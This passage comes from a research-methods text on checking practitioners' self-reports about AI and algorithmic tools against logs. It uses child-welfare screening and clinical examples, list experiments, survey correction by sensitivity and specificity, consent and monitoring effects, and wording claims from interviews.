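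The researchers hoped that interviews would explain why the gap was smaller for workers than for the tool. Four screeners and three supervisors said they did not base decisions on a family's race. Five screeners said they did consider race, to allow for prejudice in the reports that reached them. Six screeners and three supervisors thought the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services.

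Black families tend to have more of this history, so a worker who discounted it would narrow the gap without thinking about race, and the records could show the same pattern if the worker were deliberately correcting for prejudice. The records do suggest that workers were not simply trying to narrow the gap, because some of their decisions widened it. In the original data, they screened out 17.6 percent of all white children despite scores of 15 or more, and screened in 13.1 percent of all Black children despite lower scores.

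Workers can accurately report why they ignored a high score even if they misunderstand what caused it. One said that being on welfare raised a family's score, but the version of the tool then in use did not include public assistance data. This belief could still have led the worker to discount high scores for poor families. Cheng and colleagues treat the whole explanation as a hypothesis. To test it, they could compare families with the same score and see whether workers more often screened out those with a long history of using public services.

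The interviews also took place three years after the last decision in the data. Four of the nine screeners had held their jobs for three years or less, so they had apparently not made any of the decisions the researchers wanted to explain. The four supervisors, who make the final decisions, had all been in their jobs for at least five years, but they would have had to remember how they worked with an earlier version of the tool.

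The next table shows how far each kind of evidence supports some of the claims from these studies.

| Claim | Interviews and observation | Decision records |
|---|---|---|
| Workers feel pressure not to override the tool too often | Enough on their own | Don't show what workers feel |
| The tool alone would have produced a larger racial gap | Not needed | Enough on their own, if the tool investigates at 15 or more |
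| Workers narrowed the gap by discounting a family's use of public services | Suggested the explanation | Needed to test it |
| Pressure makes workers follow the score more often | Some workers say that it does | Needed to find out how much |

### Asking about particular cases

An interviewer can avoid some misreporting by asking a screener about a case from the same day rather than how they generally use the score. Kawakami and colleagues asked workers about particular decisions while the workers were making them and just afterwards, though not while a screener was on the phone.

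If the screener chose the case, she would probably pick a memorable override, so the interviewer should pick cases at random from the log and include some in which the screener agreed with the score.

The log can also become part of the interview:

1. Pick a few of her recent cases by a fixed rule.
2. Ask her to describe each one before she sees the log.
3. Show her the log and ask her to explain any differences.
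4. Ask whether the log itself could be wrong or have left something out.
5. Keep both of her accounts.

If the interviewer shows a practitioner the log first, she may fit her story to it, and the interviewer can't find out what she would have said without it. Her explanation can still be a rationalisation. But she may be able to explain something in the log that a researcher would misread. Kawakami and colleagues learned that workers sometimes ran the score with and without a particular relative to see how much that person affected it. In a log, these extra runs could look like indecision or an attempt to manipulate the score.

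Cheng and colleagues used a weaker version of this method. They showed workers charts comparing the whole office's decisions with the tool's recommendations and asked what they thought. One supervisor said the smaller racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome". The supervisor may be right, but nobody can remember producing a statistical pattern across thousands of decisions, so workers had to guess at its causes, much like the observers in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment. The charts also came from the original data. Researchers should check a log before they ask people to explain it, because people may give a plausible reason for something that never happened.

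A diary can cover many more cases than an interview. After each call, a screener could record what she planned to recommend before she saw the score, what she recommended afterwards, and anything she knew that wasn't in the file. Comparing the diary with the call log would show how many entries she had missed. If most of the missing entries came from busy shifts, the diary would leave out the calls she had the least time to think about. Like any requirement to record a first opinion, keeping the diary could also change how she decides.

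### List experiments

People who are embarrassed about what they do may still be reluctant to report it in a diary or a log-prompted interview, because the researcher knows whose answers they are. In a list experiment, each person reports only how many statements on a list apply to them, which hides their answer about any one statement.

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of its doctors have signed an AI-drafted note without reading all of it. It randomly divides 400 doctors into two groups of 200. Each doctor in the first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I worked a night shift last month", and reports how many are true. Each doctor in the second group does the same with those three statements and a fourth, "I have signed an AI-drafted note without reading all of it".

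| Group | Average number of true statements |
|---|---|
| Three harmless statements | 1.50 |
| The same three and the sensitive one | 1.80 |

The difference of 0.30 means that about 30 percent of the doctors have signed a note without reading all of it. But if the counts have a standard deviation of 0.9, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 48 percent. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points would take about 2,500 doctors in each group, which is more than most hospitals have.

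*Hidden Topics* (2026) describes the method's two assumptions, which are that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change people's answers to the others and that people report the total honestly. If all four statements are true for a doctor, answering "four" reveals that she signed a note unread. Sehgal and colleagues reduced this risk by combining statements that many, some and few people would agree with. They also used two lists, so each person served as a comparison for one and a test for the other, which provided more information from the same number of people.

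*The Social Desirability Atlas* warns that methods meant to reduce flattering answers, such as list experiments, can also confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive. Sehgal and colleagues made people complete a practice count correctly before they started.

People may also be more willing to answer directly than researchers fear. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) reports a survey in which 112 of 180 users told the researchers they had hidden their use of a language model from someone. The survey can't show how many others had hidden their use but didn't admit it.

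Comparing a list experiment with a direct question can also reveal exaggeration. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, Alex Imas, one of the researchers behind the survey of students, agreed that employees might overreport their AI use if their employer wants them to use it. The list experiment should then give a lower figure than the direct question.

### Correcting a survey

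A hospital that can't examine every clinician's log could examine the logs of a randomly chosen few and use them to correct a survey of everyone. These few are the *validation subsample*. Suppose 80 percent of clinicians say they check the AI's advice. The hospital needs two figures from the subsample:

- *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of clinicians who say they check, out of those who do.
- *Specificity* (Sp) is the share who admit they don't check, out of those who don't.

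If p is the true share of clinicians who check and q is the share who say they do, then:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

The first part of the right-hand side counts clinicians who check and say so, and the second counts those who don't check but claim to. Solving for p gives:

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

With q = 0.80, Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.50, the true share is 0.30 ÷ 0.45, or 67 percent. If Sp is 0.30, the true share falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.25, or 40 percent. The next table uses 300 clinicians to show why.

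| | Sp = 0.50 | Sp = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Check the advice | 200 | 120 |
| Check it and say so | 190 | 114 |
| Don't check it but say they do | 50 | 126 |
| Total who say they check | 240 (80%) | 240 (80%) |

The survey gives the same result in both hospitals, although one has 80 more clinicians who check.

The correction depends on several assumptions. The first is that the log correctly shows who checks. If a clinician checks the advice in a textbook, the log may miss it, and she would be counted as someone who says she checks but doesn't. This makes the estimated specificity too low, which makes the corrected figure too low.

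Clinicians in the subsample must also answer the survey as accurately as everyone else. Choosing them at random helps, but only if most of them agree to take part. They may answer more carefully if they know that the hospital will compare their answers with their logs, so it is better to survey everyone before asking for access to any logs. Accuracy may also differ between hospitals because clinicians may have different reasons to exaggerate, so a hospital shouldn't use sensitivity and specificity estimates from another hospital.

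Each clinician also has to be counted as either checking or not checking. Most clinicians probably check some of the time, so the survey question could be whether they check at least nine cases in ten, and the hospital could apply the same standard to the logs.

Finally, Se and Sp must add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, clinicians who check and clinicians who don't are equally likely to say they check, so their answers carry no information and the formula divides by zero. Unless it is due to chance, an impossible result means that the subsample's figures don't apply to the rest of the hospital. For example, with Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.50, at least half of any group should say they check, so if only 40 percent said so, the formula would give a negative share of clinicians who check.

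Even if all the assumptions hold, a small subsample gives a very uncertain correction. Suppose the hospital finds 20 clinicians who don't check, and 10 of them admit it. Its estimate of specificity is 0.50, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.73. This uncertainty alone means the true share of clinicians who check could be anywhere from about 32 to 78 percent.

### Consent and workplace monitoring

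To compare a person's answers with her log, someone has to link the two. An anonymous survey makes this impossible, as it did for Virginia's judges. Anthropic linked its users' survey answers to their sessions using methods meant to protect their privacy, and a hospital could have an outside party hold the code that connects each clinician with her records. Either way, people should be able to refuse. Sehgal and colleagues asked 767 people who had already donated their ChatGPT histories to also share their records from Prolific, the research platform, and 425 agreed. Those who refused had used ChatGPT about as much per day as those who agreed, which makes it somewhat less likely that the refusals distorted the results.

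Removing names may not protect people in a small office. Kawakami and colleagues reported the workers' backgrounds only as totals, and left participant labels off some sensitive quotations. Workers' identities are harder to protect in logs, because colleagues may know who was working when a particular call came in. The records also concern people other than the workers. Cheng and colleagues' data covered 39,429 children, and a screener can't consent on behalf of the families she assesses.

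An interview can create privacy problems too. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering*, Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) had people in Brazil use their own accounts to talk about their work with an interviewer built on ChatGPT. The researchers told participants not to disclose confidential information, but did not explain in detail what the platform might keep or use for training. They recommend explaining this in future.

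Monitoring can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Workers at the Allegheny hotline had attended or heard about monthly meetings where county analysts discussed how often staff overrode the automatic flag. They didn't know of any official limit, but some felt they had overridden it too often in certain months. Some said they sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement, and one mentioned not wanting to "be accused of not using the tool". The agreement rate in the county's records therefore partly measures how staff react to having their overrides counted.

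Staff must also explain each override in writing, which they found tedious, so a screener may follow a score just to save time. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. The county could check this by counting overrides each year, but a decline wouldn't show whether pressure had caused it, since staff might instead have come to agree with the tool.

Extra logging for a study could put similar pressure on practitioners, particularly if they think their managers will see the results. The researcher should get a written promise from the agency that managers won't see individual records, and tell practitioners about it before they decide whether to take part. If they agree, she can also use logs from before the study began to check whether their decisions changed once they knew she was looking.

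### Wording claims from interviews

Researchers who have only interviews can still report a good deal, as long as they describe what people said and don't claim that those people acted accordingly. The left-hand column below lists claims that interviews can't support, and the right-hand column rewords them so that interviews can support them. The numbers are invented.

| Too strong | Supported by interviews alone |
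|---|---|
| "Clinicians check the AI's advice." | "Nine of the 12 clinicians we interviewed said they usually check the AI's advice. We did not observe whether they do." |
| "The score rarely changes decisions." | "Most of the screeners we interviewed said the score rarely changed their decisions." |
| "Monitoring makes staff follow the tool." | "Four screeners said they had followed the score against their own judgement because managers counted overrides." |
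| "Staff will catch the tool's errors." | "Staff expect to notice when the tool is wrong, and described two occasions when they thought it was." |
| "Explanations increase trust." | "Seven interviewees said explanations would make them trust the tool more." |
| "75 percent of clinicians distrust the tool." | "Nine of the 12 clinicians we interviewed said they did not trust the tool." |

The wording should also make clear who could have been in the sample. In Gheyi and colleagues' study, 60 of 66 participants rated the AI interview positively. But the researchers don't know how many people started an interview and gave up, so they limit their conclusion to those who submitted a completed one.
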